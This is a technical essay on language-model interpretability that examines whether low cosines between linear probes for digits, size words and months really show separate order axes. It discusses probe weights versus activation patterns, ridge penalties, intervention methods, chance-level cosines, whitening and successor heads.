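The first principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions in the two subspaces, so it gets smaller by chance as the subspaces gain dimensions. Principal angles also don't depend on how the items are arranged within each subspace. If two sets of items form circles in the same plane, their principal angles are 0 even if one set runs clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

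We would also still have to find the planes, and seven weekdays or twelve months give us few points to fit them to, so more contexts would help. Gupta and colleagues took ordinary web text that ended in a weekday, swapped in the other six days, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This reduced the scatter around each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, because most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. The same method would work for months, and would give a more reliable plane than twelve words fed in on their own.

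## Whether a probe finds the direction the model uses

Even if digits and size words lie on straight lines, Singh's comparison depends on a second premise, that each probe direction matches the direction of its line. The weights that predict rank most accurately don't have to point the way activations move as rank increases, and the model's later layers may use a third direction. Two domains can therefore have nearly orthogonal probes and still share an encoding direction.

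### The best readout and the encoding direction

Take two domains with four items each. Apart from its rank r, each item has some unrelated property n, such as how common the word is, which also affects its activation. In domain A the activations are (r + n, 0.2n, 0), and in domain B they are (r + n, 0, 0.2n):

| Rank r | Noise n | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0.2, 0) | (2, 0, 0.2) |
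| 2 | −1 | (1, −0.2, 0) | (1, 0, −0.2) |
| 3 | −1 | (2, −0.2, 0) | (2, 0, −0.2) |
| 4 | 1 | (5, 0.2, 0) | (5, 0, 0.2) |

Raising the rank by one while holding n fixed moves the activation by (1, 0, 0) in both domains, so they have the same encoding direction. But the first number alone doesn't reveal the rank, since it is 2 for both the first item and the third. An accurate probe has to cancel the noise, and in domain A it can do this with the second number:

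(r + n) − 5 × 0.2n = r

The weights for domain A are therefore (1, −5, 0). In domain B, the noise appears in the third number, so the weights are (1, 0, −5). Both probes predict every rank exactly and differ only in how they remove the noise. The cosine between them is 1/26, or about 0.04, even though rank moves both domains in the same direction. That is well below 0.2, the limit for all of Singh's cosines.

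Neuroscientists met this problem when using similar formulas to decode brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish an extraction filter, the weights that read out a signal, from an activation pattern, the direction in which the signal appears in the recordings. In their simplest example, one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best readout subtracts the second from the first, so both electrodes get equally large weights, although the second contains none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

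Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a filter into a pattern. For a single probe with weights w, the pattern a is

a = Σw / Var(w · h)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how each pair of entries varies together. This amounts to taking the covariance of each entry of the activation with the probe's prediction, and dividing by the variance of the predictions. In domain A, the predictions are the ranks themselves, with variance 1.25. The first entry has a covariance of 1.25 with them, and the other two have a covariance of zero, so the pattern is (1, 0, 0). The same calculation gives (1, 0, 0) for domain B, and the cosine between the domains rises from 0.04 to 1.

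A filter and its pattern point the same way if the entries of the data are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say the channels of real brain recordings are almost always correlated, and there is little reason to expect a language model's activations to differ.

One can also fit the regression in reverse, predicting each entry of the activation from the rank. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe, as opposed to the usual decoding probe, and argues that the two provide complementary information. For ten digits, a decoding probe has to find 1,536 weights from ten examples, while an encoding probe fits 1,536 separate lines to ten points each, and the slopes of those lines together give the direction.

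In language models, a probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes that each separate two groups of activations. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the two groups' average activations, with a cosine of 0.99. It also changed less than the weights when the researchers refitted the probe on different parts of the data.

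These probes sorted activations into categories and had more data than Singh's, so the figures may not apply to rank. But suppose two domains share exactly the same pattern, and each domain's probe has a cosine of 0.30 with it. If the remaining parts of the two probes are unrelated, the cosine between the probes is 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09. This is within the range that Singh took as evidence of separate axes.

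A single stray item can change a pattern's direction a lot. In the earlier example of nine digits on a line and a stray "0", the pattern for all ten digits is 49 degrees away from the line, because "0" has the lowest rank and lies far out on one side. The exact readout is only 3 degrees away. If we leave out "0", the pattern matches the line. Singh's "0" also sat apart from the other digits, so it would be worth computing both the pattern and the exact readout with and without it.

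### Ten items in 1,536 dimensions

The toy domains have only three dimensions, while activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B have 1,536. Ten activations span at most nine dimensions after we subtract their average. The ranks alone do not determine the probe's weights in the other dimensions, and a ridge penalty sets those weights to zero. But the probe's direction within the nine dimensions still depends on the size of the penalty. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how, using the principal components of the activations as axes.

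Let zⱼ be item j's coordinate along one component and rⱼ its rank, both with their averages subtracted. Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, so the ridge problem splits into a separate problem for each component. The weight w on one component minimises

Σ (w zⱼ − rⱼ)² + λw²

The slope of this expression with respect to w must be zero at the minimum:

Σ zⱼ(w zⱼ − rⱼ) + λw = 0

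Solving for w and dividing the top and bottom by the number of items N gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/N)

where the covariance is between the component and rank, and the variance is the component's own.

Without a penalty, each weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a component that barely varies can get a large weight. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 20 with the ranks 1 to 10, a correlation of 0.70. Another has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.05, a correlation of 0.17. The unpenalised weights are 0.2 and 5, so the probe points almost entirely along the second component. With λ = 10, the weights become 0.198 and 0.050, and the probe points mostly along the first.

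A correlation of 0.17 is not unusual in a list this short. The typical correlation between rank and an unrelated component is about 1/√N for N items, or 0.32 for ten. An unpenalised probe will therefore put large weights on components that vary little and correlate with rank only by chance.

The same thing happens in the toy domains. Here are the ridge probes for different penalties, with each probe scaled so that its first weight is 1:

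| λ | Probe for A | Probe for B | R² on the four items | Cosine between probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −5, 0) | (1, 0, −5) | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | (1, −3.08, 0) | (1, 0, −3.08) | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 1 | (1, −0.69, 0) | (1, 0, −0.69) | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08, 0) | (1, 0, −0.08) | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The cosine goes from 0.04 to 0.99 as the penalty grows, even though the activations are the same in every row. The cosine is lowest for the probes that predict rank best, so a researcher who chose λ by how well the probe predicts would pick a small value here and conclude that the domains have separate axes. We don't know Singh's λ, so we can't tell which row the published cosines resemble.

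As λ grows, the variance in the formula matters less and the weights become proportional to the covariances, which point in the same direction as the activation pattern from the reverse regression, where rank predicts the activations. The direction of a very heavily penalised probe is therefore close to an estimate of the encoding direction, although the probe predicts rank poorly.

The penalty isn't always this important. Suppose each item has its own component, and these components are equally long and at right angles to one another and to the encoding direction. The ridge probe then has the same direction as the pattern for every λ, but neither matches the encoding direction exactly. If there are ten items, and each one's own component is as long as the distance along the encoding direction from the first item to the last, both have a cosine of 0.71 with that direction.

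### The direction that later layers use

An encoding direction describes how activations vary, but the model may not use all of that variation. Suppose a later layer computes rank as the dot product of the activation with a weight vector u. Moving the activation by a vector v then changes the computed rank by u · v.

In domain A, the later layer might use the weights (1, −5, 0), which cancel the noise. The exact probe would then have found the direction the model uses. Or the layer might use only the first number and leave the noise in. To distinguish these cases, we can take the items with ranks 1 and 4, which both have n = 1, replace the first item's component along some direction with the second's, and see what changes.

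Swapping along (1, 0, 0) changes the first number from 2 to 5, so a layer that uses only that number has its reading rise by 3, as it should. Swapping along the probe direction moves the activation by only (0.12, −0.58, 0). The probe now predicts rank 4, but the layer's reading has risen by only 0.12. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate and its prediction can change fully with a swap, even when the swap has little effect on the model.

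Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for the direction the model uses, starting from a random one. It runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces the base activation's component along the direction with the source's. If the direction carries the property of interest, the model should now answer as if the base had the source's value. DAS measures the error, adjusts the direction slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over many pairs. It can also learn a plane or a larger subspace by swapping several coordinates at once.

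In an early successful intervention on a numeric property, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Attributes in Language Models*, found directions along which they could make a language model state progressively later birth years for a person. According to Emneby and colleagues, they found these directions with partial least squares, which chooses directions by their covariance with the property. Its first direction is the covariance direction that a heavily penalised ridge probe approaches, so the result does not show that an unpenalised probe would have worked.

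### How the penalty changes an intervention

Emneby and colleagues tested this directly by comparing unpenalised probes, ridge probes and DAS on the same activations. Their first test used a four-layer Transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, the network must track how probable each hidden state is. The researchers could calculate those probabilities exactly, as well as the correct output for any change to them.

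The unpenalised probe recovered the probabilities almost perfectly, but steering the network with it had virtually no effect. Its plane was 89.8 degrees from the plane DAS found, measured by the larger principal angle. More than 90% of the probe's squared weight was on one component whose variance was about 10⁻¹⁸. The best ridge probe recovered the probabilities less accurately, but its plane was 28.9 degrees from the DAS plane, and it steered the network almost as well as DAS did.

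When Emneby and colleagues held out part of the data, the unpenalised probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe but could not steer the network, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the failure. The leave-one-out scores in Singh's study also measure only prediction, so they would not detect a probe like this.

The second test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next digit was the decade. The researchers probed the last token of the name at layer 8, swapped its component along each direction with that of another person, and compared the decade the model then expected with the other person's real decade:

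| Direction | Angle to DAS | Prediction error of the probe | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 84.7° | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 26.3° | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0° | 0.69 | 6.4 |

Both errors are mean squared errors, the first on birth years rescaled to have a variance of 1 and the second in decades. Swapping along the unpenalised direction achieved nothing, since the error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halved that error, but 6.4 still means a typical miss of about two and a half decades, so even the best single direction controls only part of the answer.

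To test whether the unpenalised probe contained a useful direction mixed in with many useless ones, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights. They found none that affected the output. The ridge direction made little use of the top component, which had about 6,700 times as much variance as the ridge direction, so the ridge probe was not simply following the largest source of variation.

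If two domains shared the direction the model uses, and each domain's probe were 26.3 degrees from it with errors unrelated to the other's, the cosine between the probes would be 0.80. If each probe were 84.7 degrees away, the cosine would be 0.01. The cosine test could therefore detect a shared direction with the first kind of probe but not with the second.

Emneby and colleagues chose λ by the results of interventions, so their ridge probe was tuned with some causal information that an ordinary one lacks. Choosing among about a dozen penalties is not enough to explain how close the probe came to DAS, but a λ chosen only for how well the probe predicts might do much worse. A heavy penalty is not a safe default either, because in Llama-2-7B both the angle to DAS and the error after the swap got worse again when the penalty was too large. The result also comes from only one language model,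 with thousands of examples. With ten items, even the best λ may not give a direction that steers the model.

I would take the negative result more seriously than the recommendation to use ridge. The formula for the weights explains why an unpenalised probe can go wrong in any model, but the success of the ridge probes was observed in only two cases.

### A disputed result on calendar dates

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) are much more pessimistic about probes in *When and How Long?*. Their models include the Qwen2.5-1.5B that Singh used. They asked models questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" and fitted a ridge probe to predict the sine and cosine of the day of the year. In Gemma 2 2B, the probe reached an R² of 0.98, but deleting its directions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Deleting four other directions in the same layer lowered accuracy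 from 42% to 0%.

Fadnavis and colleagues call the average principal angle between the two subspaces the readout–mediator angle. It was about 88 degrees, compared with 88.3 for random subspaces. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the angle was 86.9 degrees, deleting four directions lowered accuracy from 44% to 0%, while deleting four random ones lowered it by 0.2 points. They also found angles near 88 degrees for single-digit addition and for movement along a number line in Gemma 2 2B. They conclude that probes generally miss the directions that models use.

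If that is right, Singh may have compared directions that have nothing to do with how the model processes order. But the experiment is weaker evidence than the size of its effect suggests. Fadnavis and colleagues call their method DAS, but they searched for the directions whose deletion most damaged the answer instead of training on swaps. The model might need such a direction to give any sensible answer, even if the direction doesn't represent the date.

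Results from Gemma suggest that this happened. After the deletion, the model no longer began its answers with a number, even a wrong one. The deletion also raised the model's loss on the correct answer by 69. A model guessing evenly among 256,000 tokens, roughly the size of Gemma's vocabulary, would have a loss of about 12.5, so the deletion did far more than remove information about dates.

Fadnavis and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on date questions was 12.6 times the average loss on 240 prompts that did not involve calendars, so the deletion did not break the model altogether. However, it could have damaged a more specific ability, such as beginning an answer with a number. Their own analysis gives some support to this reading, because the features closest to the damaging directions in the layer where they made the deletion responded to forms of "to be" and made number tokens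 more likely.

The small effect of deleting the probe's directions is also open to question. According to the supplement, the deletion acted on the position just before the answer. If it acted only there, both dates were still available to the model at their own tokens, which would explain why it could still answer.

The probe's high score is also less impressive than it looks, because a probe that used only the month would score about 0.98. Most of the variation in the day of the year is between months. This probably explains why the same kind of probe scored 0.956 on an untrained Pythia 1.4B. A probe can distinguish the tokens "March" and "June" even if their vectors are random, and a held-out date usually shares its month with dates in the probe's training set. Singh's leave-one-out test is harder in this respect, because most of the held-out words share no token with the rest of their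 list.

This study supports the weaker claim that a probe can succeed without finding the direction the model uses. It doesn't establish that probes are usually unrelated to the model's computation. The ridge probe for birth years is a counterexample, because it was 26.3 degrees from a direction found by swaps, while a random direction would be close to 90 degrees away.

### Neat geometry in layers that may not use it

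Whether a model uses a direction can also depend on the layer. Cacioli compared activations for numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations from one second to a year, and distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a similar Mistral model, the spacing of the activations was closer to logarithmic than linear in all three domains at all 16 later layers. So the activations for "10" and "100" were about as far apart as those for "100" and "1,000".

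Yet both models were at chance when asked to compare durations or distances. The questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing sizes. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

In the Llama model, Cacioli's interventions on number size had 4.1 times the effect of random shifts at an early layer, but only 1.2 times where the spacing was clearest. These results are less decisive than the ratios suggest. The larger effect was a shift of only 2.8 percentage points, and Cacioli gives the smaller one as 0.1 points in one place and 1.1 in another. The 1.1 figure fits the ratio of 1.2. In Mistral, the ratios were 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22, a much smaller difference between layers.

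Cacioli also did not test several independent directions, although more than one probe direction could fit the data. The later layers might use number size through another direction, or in a way that no single direction captures.

Logarithmic spacing creates a further problem for a probe that predicts rank. If ten items lie exactly on a line, spaced as the logarithms of 1 to 10, their positions account for 91% of the variance in rank. An unpenalised probe will use any other components it can to fit the remaining 9%, which tilts its direction away from the line. Cacioli avoided this by predicting the logarithm of size. For digits and size words, one could fit both kinds of probe and check whether the direction changes.

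Singh could check much of the second premise without running the model again. He or she could use the same activations to compute the pattern for each domain, repeat the probes with a range of penalties, and see whether the cosines stay low. Learning which directions the model uses would require swapping activations while it answers questions such as "Which is larger, 3 or 7?" and "Which is larger, tiny or huge?". Comparing domains would be most informative in a layer where these swaps change the answers to both questions.

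## How to read a cosine near zero

The third premise, that a cosine below 0.2 means the two directions are unrelated, does not always hold. A cosine of 0.15 can be good evidence of a shared direction or no evidence at all, depending on the chance level and on the cosine that a shared direction would give when measured with some error.

### Cosines between random directions

Suppose u and v are two random directions of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. Rotating the whole space leaves the angle between them unchanged, so we can turn it until v = (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine u · v is then simply the first entry of u. The squares of u's entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

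1/√d

*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-1.5B with activations of 1,536 entries. The cosine between two random directions of that size has a standard deviation of 0.026, so about 95% of random pairs would have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05.

A cosine of 0.2 is nearly eight standard deviations from zero, so two random directions would almost never reach it. Two directions with this cosine are still far from identical, because moving an activation one unit along the first moves it only 0.2 units along the second.

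Singh compared three pairs of domains at each of 28 layers, which gives 84 cosines. Among 84 independent pairs of random directions, the largest cosine would typically be about 0.07 in absolute value. Singh's cosines rose slightly in the last layers. If any reached 0.15 there, it would be nearly six standard deviations from zero, and calling it "nearly orthogonal" would be misleading.

### Measuring the chance level

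The formula 1/√d assumes that every direction is equally likely. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, and probes inherit this unevenness. Let pⱼ be the share of the variance along principal component j, and suppose that two unrelated probes both tend to put a share pⱼ of their squared weight on that component. The standard deviation of their cosine is then roughly

√(Σ pⱼ²)

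If 1,536 components hold equal shares of the variance, the typical size of a cosine between random directions is again 0.026. If ten components each hold 5% of the variance and the others split the remaining half evenly, the typical size is 0.16, so a cosine of 0.2 is not unusual.

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) reports some measurements of this unevenness in Llama-3.2-1B. In one late layer, the first principal component explained just under 7% of the variance, the second just under 6%, and the first ten together just under 30%. With those shares, the formula gives at least 0.11, about five times the value for random directions in the model's 2,048 dimensions. The average cosine between two raw activations at the same token position was as high as 0.98, but much of that probably comes from an offset they all share, which the constant b in a probe can cancel.

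Even the second formula is only a guide, because it describes heavily penalised probes. A lightly penalised probe can put most of its weight on components that barely vary, which gives it a different chance level. It is safer to measure the chance level with the same probes and the same activations:

1. Keep the activations as they are, but assign the ranks to the items at random, shuffling each domain separately.
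2. Refit both probes with the same penalty and settings.
3. Compute the cosine between the new probe directions.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and see where the original cosine falls among the results.

Ten digits have 3,628,800 possible orders, so even a short list can be shuffled in enough ways for this test. A study that covers many layers should record the largest cosine across layers for each shuffle, then compare the largest cosine from the unshuffled data with those values.

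The sign of the cosine also matters. If digits and size words share a direction that runs from low to high, the cosine between their probe directions should be positive. A cosine of −0.15 would count against that, but Singh applies the 0.2 limit to the absolute value, so −0.15 and 0.15 are treated the same.

A cosine well outside the shuffled range shows that the two sets of ranks are related in the model's activations, but the model may not be encoding order. Low digits are more common in text than high ones, and "small" is more common than "gigantic", so both probes could be picking up a direction for word frequency. To rule this out, one could remove the part of each activation that word frequency predicts and repeat the test.

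### A shared direction hidden by noise

Now take the opposite case, in which two domains encode rank along exactly the same direction u, of length 1. After we subtract the domain's average, the activation of item i is

hᵢ = s rᵢ u + εᵢ

Here rᵢ is the item's rank minus the average rank, s is the distance the activation moves per rank, and the noise εᵢ is everything else that distinguishes the item. We assume the noise is independent across items and equally strong in every direction.

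We can estimate the encoding direction by averaging rᵢhᵢ over the N items, which gives the activation pattern up to its length. In this setting, a ridge probe points in almost the same direction, because the items' noise vectors are nearly equal in length and nearly at right angles. If V is the variance of the ranks and E² is the average squared length of the noise, the average has two parts:

- the signal, sVu, with squared length s²V²
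- the averaged noise, with a typical squared length of VE²/N

In 1,536 dimensions, the averaged noise is almost at right angles to u. The cosine between the estimate and the true direction is therefore about

sV / √(s²V² + VE²/N)

Let q be the share of the domain's variance that rank explains, so q = s²V / (s²V + E²). Substituting this in gives

√(Nq / (Nq + 1 − q))

This expression no longer contains the number of dimensions. The domains' noise terms are also unrelated to each other, so the expected cosine between the two estimates is the product of the expression's values for the two domains.

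If rank explains 30% of the variance, the expression is 0.90 for ten items and 0.91 for twelve, and the expected cosine is 0.82. If rank explains 2%, the values are 0.41 and 0.44, and the expected cosine is 0.18. The table gives the expected cosine for other shares, assuming the same share in both domains:

| Variance explained by rank | Expected cosine, 10 and 12 items |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 |
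| 30% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 0.37 |
| 2% | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.10 |

Two domains can thus share a direction perfectly and still have a cosine below Singh's limit, but the shuffled-rank test would probably detect the sharing. With a 2% share, shuffled cosines would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a cosine of 0.18 would be nearly six standard deviations from zero.

Noise of this kind is probably not what made the digit and size cosines low. The digits' order correlates at 0.81 with their second principal component. With ten items, a correlation that strong would occur by chance on at least one of the top three components only about 1% of the time. Leading components hold most of the variance, so rank probably explains more than 2% of it. Singh also found a moderate correlation for size words. If the two domains had shared a direction, their cosine should have been above 0.2,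 so the low value is some evidence for Singh's conclusion.

A short list exaggerates how much rank explains. Ten items vary in nine dimensions, so even random ranks explain a ninth of the variance on average. Suppose the digits' first two components accounted for 40% and 20% of the variance, and the ranks correlated equally weakly with every component except the second. Rank would explain 17% of the variance in the sample, but only about 5.5% after allowing for chance. For two such lists of ten items each, the expected cosine is 0.37. Singh could replace my guesses with the measured shares of variance.

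The argument fails for the twelve months because, with so few items, a correlation of 0.41 or more would occur by chance on at least one of the top three components nearly half the time. Rank may therefore explain very little of the months' variance, as we would expect if they form a circle.

The calculation also leaves out underdetermined probes, which can miss a shared direction even when rank explains most of the variance.

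One can estimate the expected cosine without assuming anything about the shape of the noise by measuring each domain twice, in two different sets of sentences. In the 2% example, if the noise differed completely between the two sets, two estimates of the ten-item direction would have a cosine of 0.17, and two estimates of the twelve-item direction would have a cosine of 0.20. The square root of the product of these two cosines, which I will call the ceiling, is 0.18. This is the cosine to expect between the domains if they share a direction.

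In practice, some of the noise would be the same in both sets of sentences. For example, the "May" token has some association with the verb wherever it appears. This makes each domain look more reliable than it is, so the ceiling is too high and a shared direction can look only partly shared.

### Opposite readings of a small cosine

Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat a cosine above chance as a sign of generality, even if it is far from 1. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases and divided the aliases into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about each group in turn, so the six training stages form an ordered domain.

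After fine-tuning, the average activations for the six groups fell in training order along one direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fitted probes to tell the first group from the last, and these were more than 90% accurate on aliases not used to fit them. The researchers then compared probe directions across token positions, test questions and separate fine-tuning runs with different aliases. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space have cosines near zero, so they took cosines "substantially different from zero" as evidence that the encoding was "quite general". When they gave one run's probes random labels, the cosines were all about zero.

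Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether two directions overlap more than expected by chance, so a cosine of 0.15 would probably count as evidence for a general encoding under their standard. Singh would count the same cosine as evidence for separate axes, because it is far from the near-identity that Singh looks for.

The inference in *Fresh in Memory* has better support because each probe had thousands of examples and the study included a random-label control. But a cosine above chance does not show that most of the encoding is shared. The comparison was also easier than Singh's, since all the runs started from the same pretrained model and every probe measured the same property. A similar direction for training order in two runs does not show whether digits and size words would share one.

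### Rescaling and whitening

A cosine also depends on the units of each entry in the activation. Suppose two domains have encoding directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, and their probes have the same two directions. If we double the first entry of every activation, the encoding directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. To keep the predictions the same, we have to halve each probe's first weight, so the probe directions become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6.

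Yao and colleagues show that cosines generally stay the same only under rotations and uniform scaling. Refitting a ridge probe after any other rescaling changes its direction further, because the penalty then affects each weight differently. Researchers often standardise each entry before fitting a probe, which is a non-uniform rescaling, so two teams could get different cosines from the same activations.

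In some parts of a model, a cosine does not describe what the model computes. Attention heads compare vectors called queries and keys by their dot product. Stretching all the keys in one direction and shrinking the queries in that direction by the same factor changes the cosines between keys but not the output. Singh avoided this problem by using the activations that pass from layer to layer, which this rescaling does not affect.

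Whitening is a more drastic rescaling that gives the activations equal variance in every direction. Suppose two encoding directions are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and the first coordinate has ten times the standard deviation of the other two across ordinary text. The cosine is 0.90, almost entirely because of the first coordinate. Whitening divides that coordinate by ten relative to the others, and the cosine falls to 0.08. If the first coordinate reflects something like word frequency, the cosine after whitening is more informative. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) whitens image representations for a similar reason, to keep dominant directions from producing high scores on their own.

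Whitening requires a covariance matrix, and ten digits are too few to estimate one in 1,536 dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) compute it from the output vectors of the model's whole vocabulary in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of that token's output vector with the final activation. If we multiply all the output vectors by an invertible matrix and the activations by the inverse of its transpose, every score stays the same. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product for comparing two directions.

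Park and colleagues propose that concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. For example, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, one such concept tells us nothing about the other. From this they derive a family of inner products, which are rules for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and choose the simplest:

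⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. This rule is equivalent to whitening those vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product. A linear probe multiplies activations just as an output vector does, so the same rule suits probe directions at the final layer. For differences between final-layer activations, the rule uses C instead of C⁻¹.

They tested the rule on 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, including a "small to big" direction fitted to pairs such as "brief" and "long". The directions for most independent concepts were nearly orthogonal, while those for related concepts, such as different verb endings, often were not. The ordinary dot product gave similar results, with some exceptions. The direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary dot product, but much less under the new rule. The directions from English to French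 and from French to German overlapped only under the new rule.

In Gemma-2B, the new rule reflected the concepts' meanings, but the ordinary dot product did not. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B also uses the same vectors for both. That is a reason to recompute Singh's final-layer cosines with the new rule. However, most of Singh's cosines come from intermediate layers, and Park and colleagues do not extend the rule to those layers.

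*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a more general objection, that whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal. It repeated a related experiment with meaningless categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same orthogonality. Words for joy were uncorrelated with the direction for sadness, although opposites would be expected to have a negative cosine. Even an untrained model with random output vectors gave similar results.

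I think this objection is right about near-zero cosines. If whitening produces them even for invented categories, we cannot conclude from them that a model has separate axes for digits and sizes. The rationale for the rule also does not predict a right angle here, because no word is both a digit and a size adjective, so the two ranks cannot vary independently within a word. A cosine far from zero after whitening would be more informative, as with the language pairs in Llama-2.

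Whitening can also lower the cosine expected for a fully shared direction. If rank lies along high-variance directions, as Singh's leading components suggest, whitening shrinks the rank signal and amplifies noise in other directions. If the share of variance that rank explains fell from 30% to 2%, the expected cosine would fall from 0.82 to 0.18.

### What to report with a cosine

A study should report each cosine with its sign, the range that shuffled ranks produce, and the ceiling. Without the last two, the same cosine of 0.15 could mean any of the following:

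| 95% range with shuffled ranks | Ceiling | What a cosine of 0.15 would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.18 | The domains may share the whole direction |
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.82 | The directions overlap slightly |
| −0.30 to 0.30 | 0.82 | No sign of overlap, and full sharing is unlikely |
| −0.30 to 0.30 | 0.18 | The test cannot tell sharing from chance |

To support Singh's conclusion, every pair of domains would have to look something like the third row. The second row would also rule out a single common direction, but the claim that each domain has "its own axis" would then be too strong.

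Readers also need to know how the study produced the directions. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to specify what kind of object they are comparing, the procedure that produced it, and where in the model they read the activations. For a test like Singh's, this means giving the layer, the input text, the way of combining tokens, any standardisation, and the penalty. It would also help to report the cosine between the activation patterns alongside the cosine between the probes, since a large gap would show that the result depends on the method.

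Yao and colleagues argue that geometry found in one trained model needs to be stable across training runs before anyone generalizes from it. Few researchers can retrain Qwen2.5-1.5B, but testing related models is much easier. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their probe tests on the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5. Measuring the cosines between the directions for digits, months and size words would take far less computation than those tests, because each model would have to process only about thirty words.

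## Evidence for a position code shared across ordered sets

The fourth premise is that two domains without a shared direction have nothing about order in common. A shared position code would be a counterexample, and the strongest evidence for one comes from attention heads that count up by one.

### Successor heads

An attention head multiplies the information it moves between tokens by a fixed matrix. Gould and colleagues found heads whose matrix turns an item into the next one in its ordered set, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", and called them successor heads.

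To find these heads, they passed each token through the model's first MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They then multiplied the result by a head's matrix and checked which tokens scored highest. A head passed for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day. It counted as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens tested, which came from numbers up to 200, number words, "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days and months, and letters.

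Successor heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model (GPT-2 Large has none). In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the second-best head. Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts in which Pythia-1.4B had to continue a numbered list, and on every one this head contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

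Gould and colleagues also examined the vectors that the head receives, because one head could work on several domains even if they don't share a code. The same matrix could turn "1" into "2" using one set of directions and "January" into "February" using another.

### Splitting a vector into position and domain

Write h(i, s) for the vector of the item in position i of domain s, so that "February" is h(2, months). Gould and colleagues' hypothesis is

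h(i, s) = pᵢ + d_s

where pᵢ depends only on the position and d_s only on the domain. To test it on the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP, they trained two linear maps, one to extract the position part of a vector and one to extract the domain part. The two parts had to add up to the original vector. Adding the position part of "2" to the domain part of "August" should then give "February".

The maps were trained on pairs of tokens and tested on 500 other pairs. A separate decoder, which converts a vector back into a token, had an accuracy of 1.00.

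This result is less impressive than it looks, because the held-out pairs consisted of tokens that also appeared in the training pairs. There were 1,041 tokens, counting variants with capitals or a leading space, and the vectors have 2,048 entries. With fewer tokens than dimensions, linear maps have enough freedom to memorise each token's position and domain. Suppose every token had a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so that no two domains shared anything. For a token with vector x, let P be the sum of the vectors of all tokens in the same position, and D the sum of the vectors of all tokens in the same domain. These two maps are linear:

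position part = ½(x + P − D)

domain part = ½(x − P + D)

The position and domain parts add up to x, as required. If we add the position part of "3" to the domain part of "January" and take the sum's dot product with each token's vector, "March" scores 1 and every other token scores at most 0.5. The accuracy would be 1.00 even without a shared code.

A better test uses Roman numerals, which weren't in the maps' training data, so the maps can't have memorised their positions. Gould and colleagues took the position part of each numeral from I to XII and added it to the domain part of the first item in each domain. Apart from I, V and X, almost every combination decoded correctly. For example, adding the position part of VI to the appropriate domain parts gave "six", "sixth", "Saturday" and "June".

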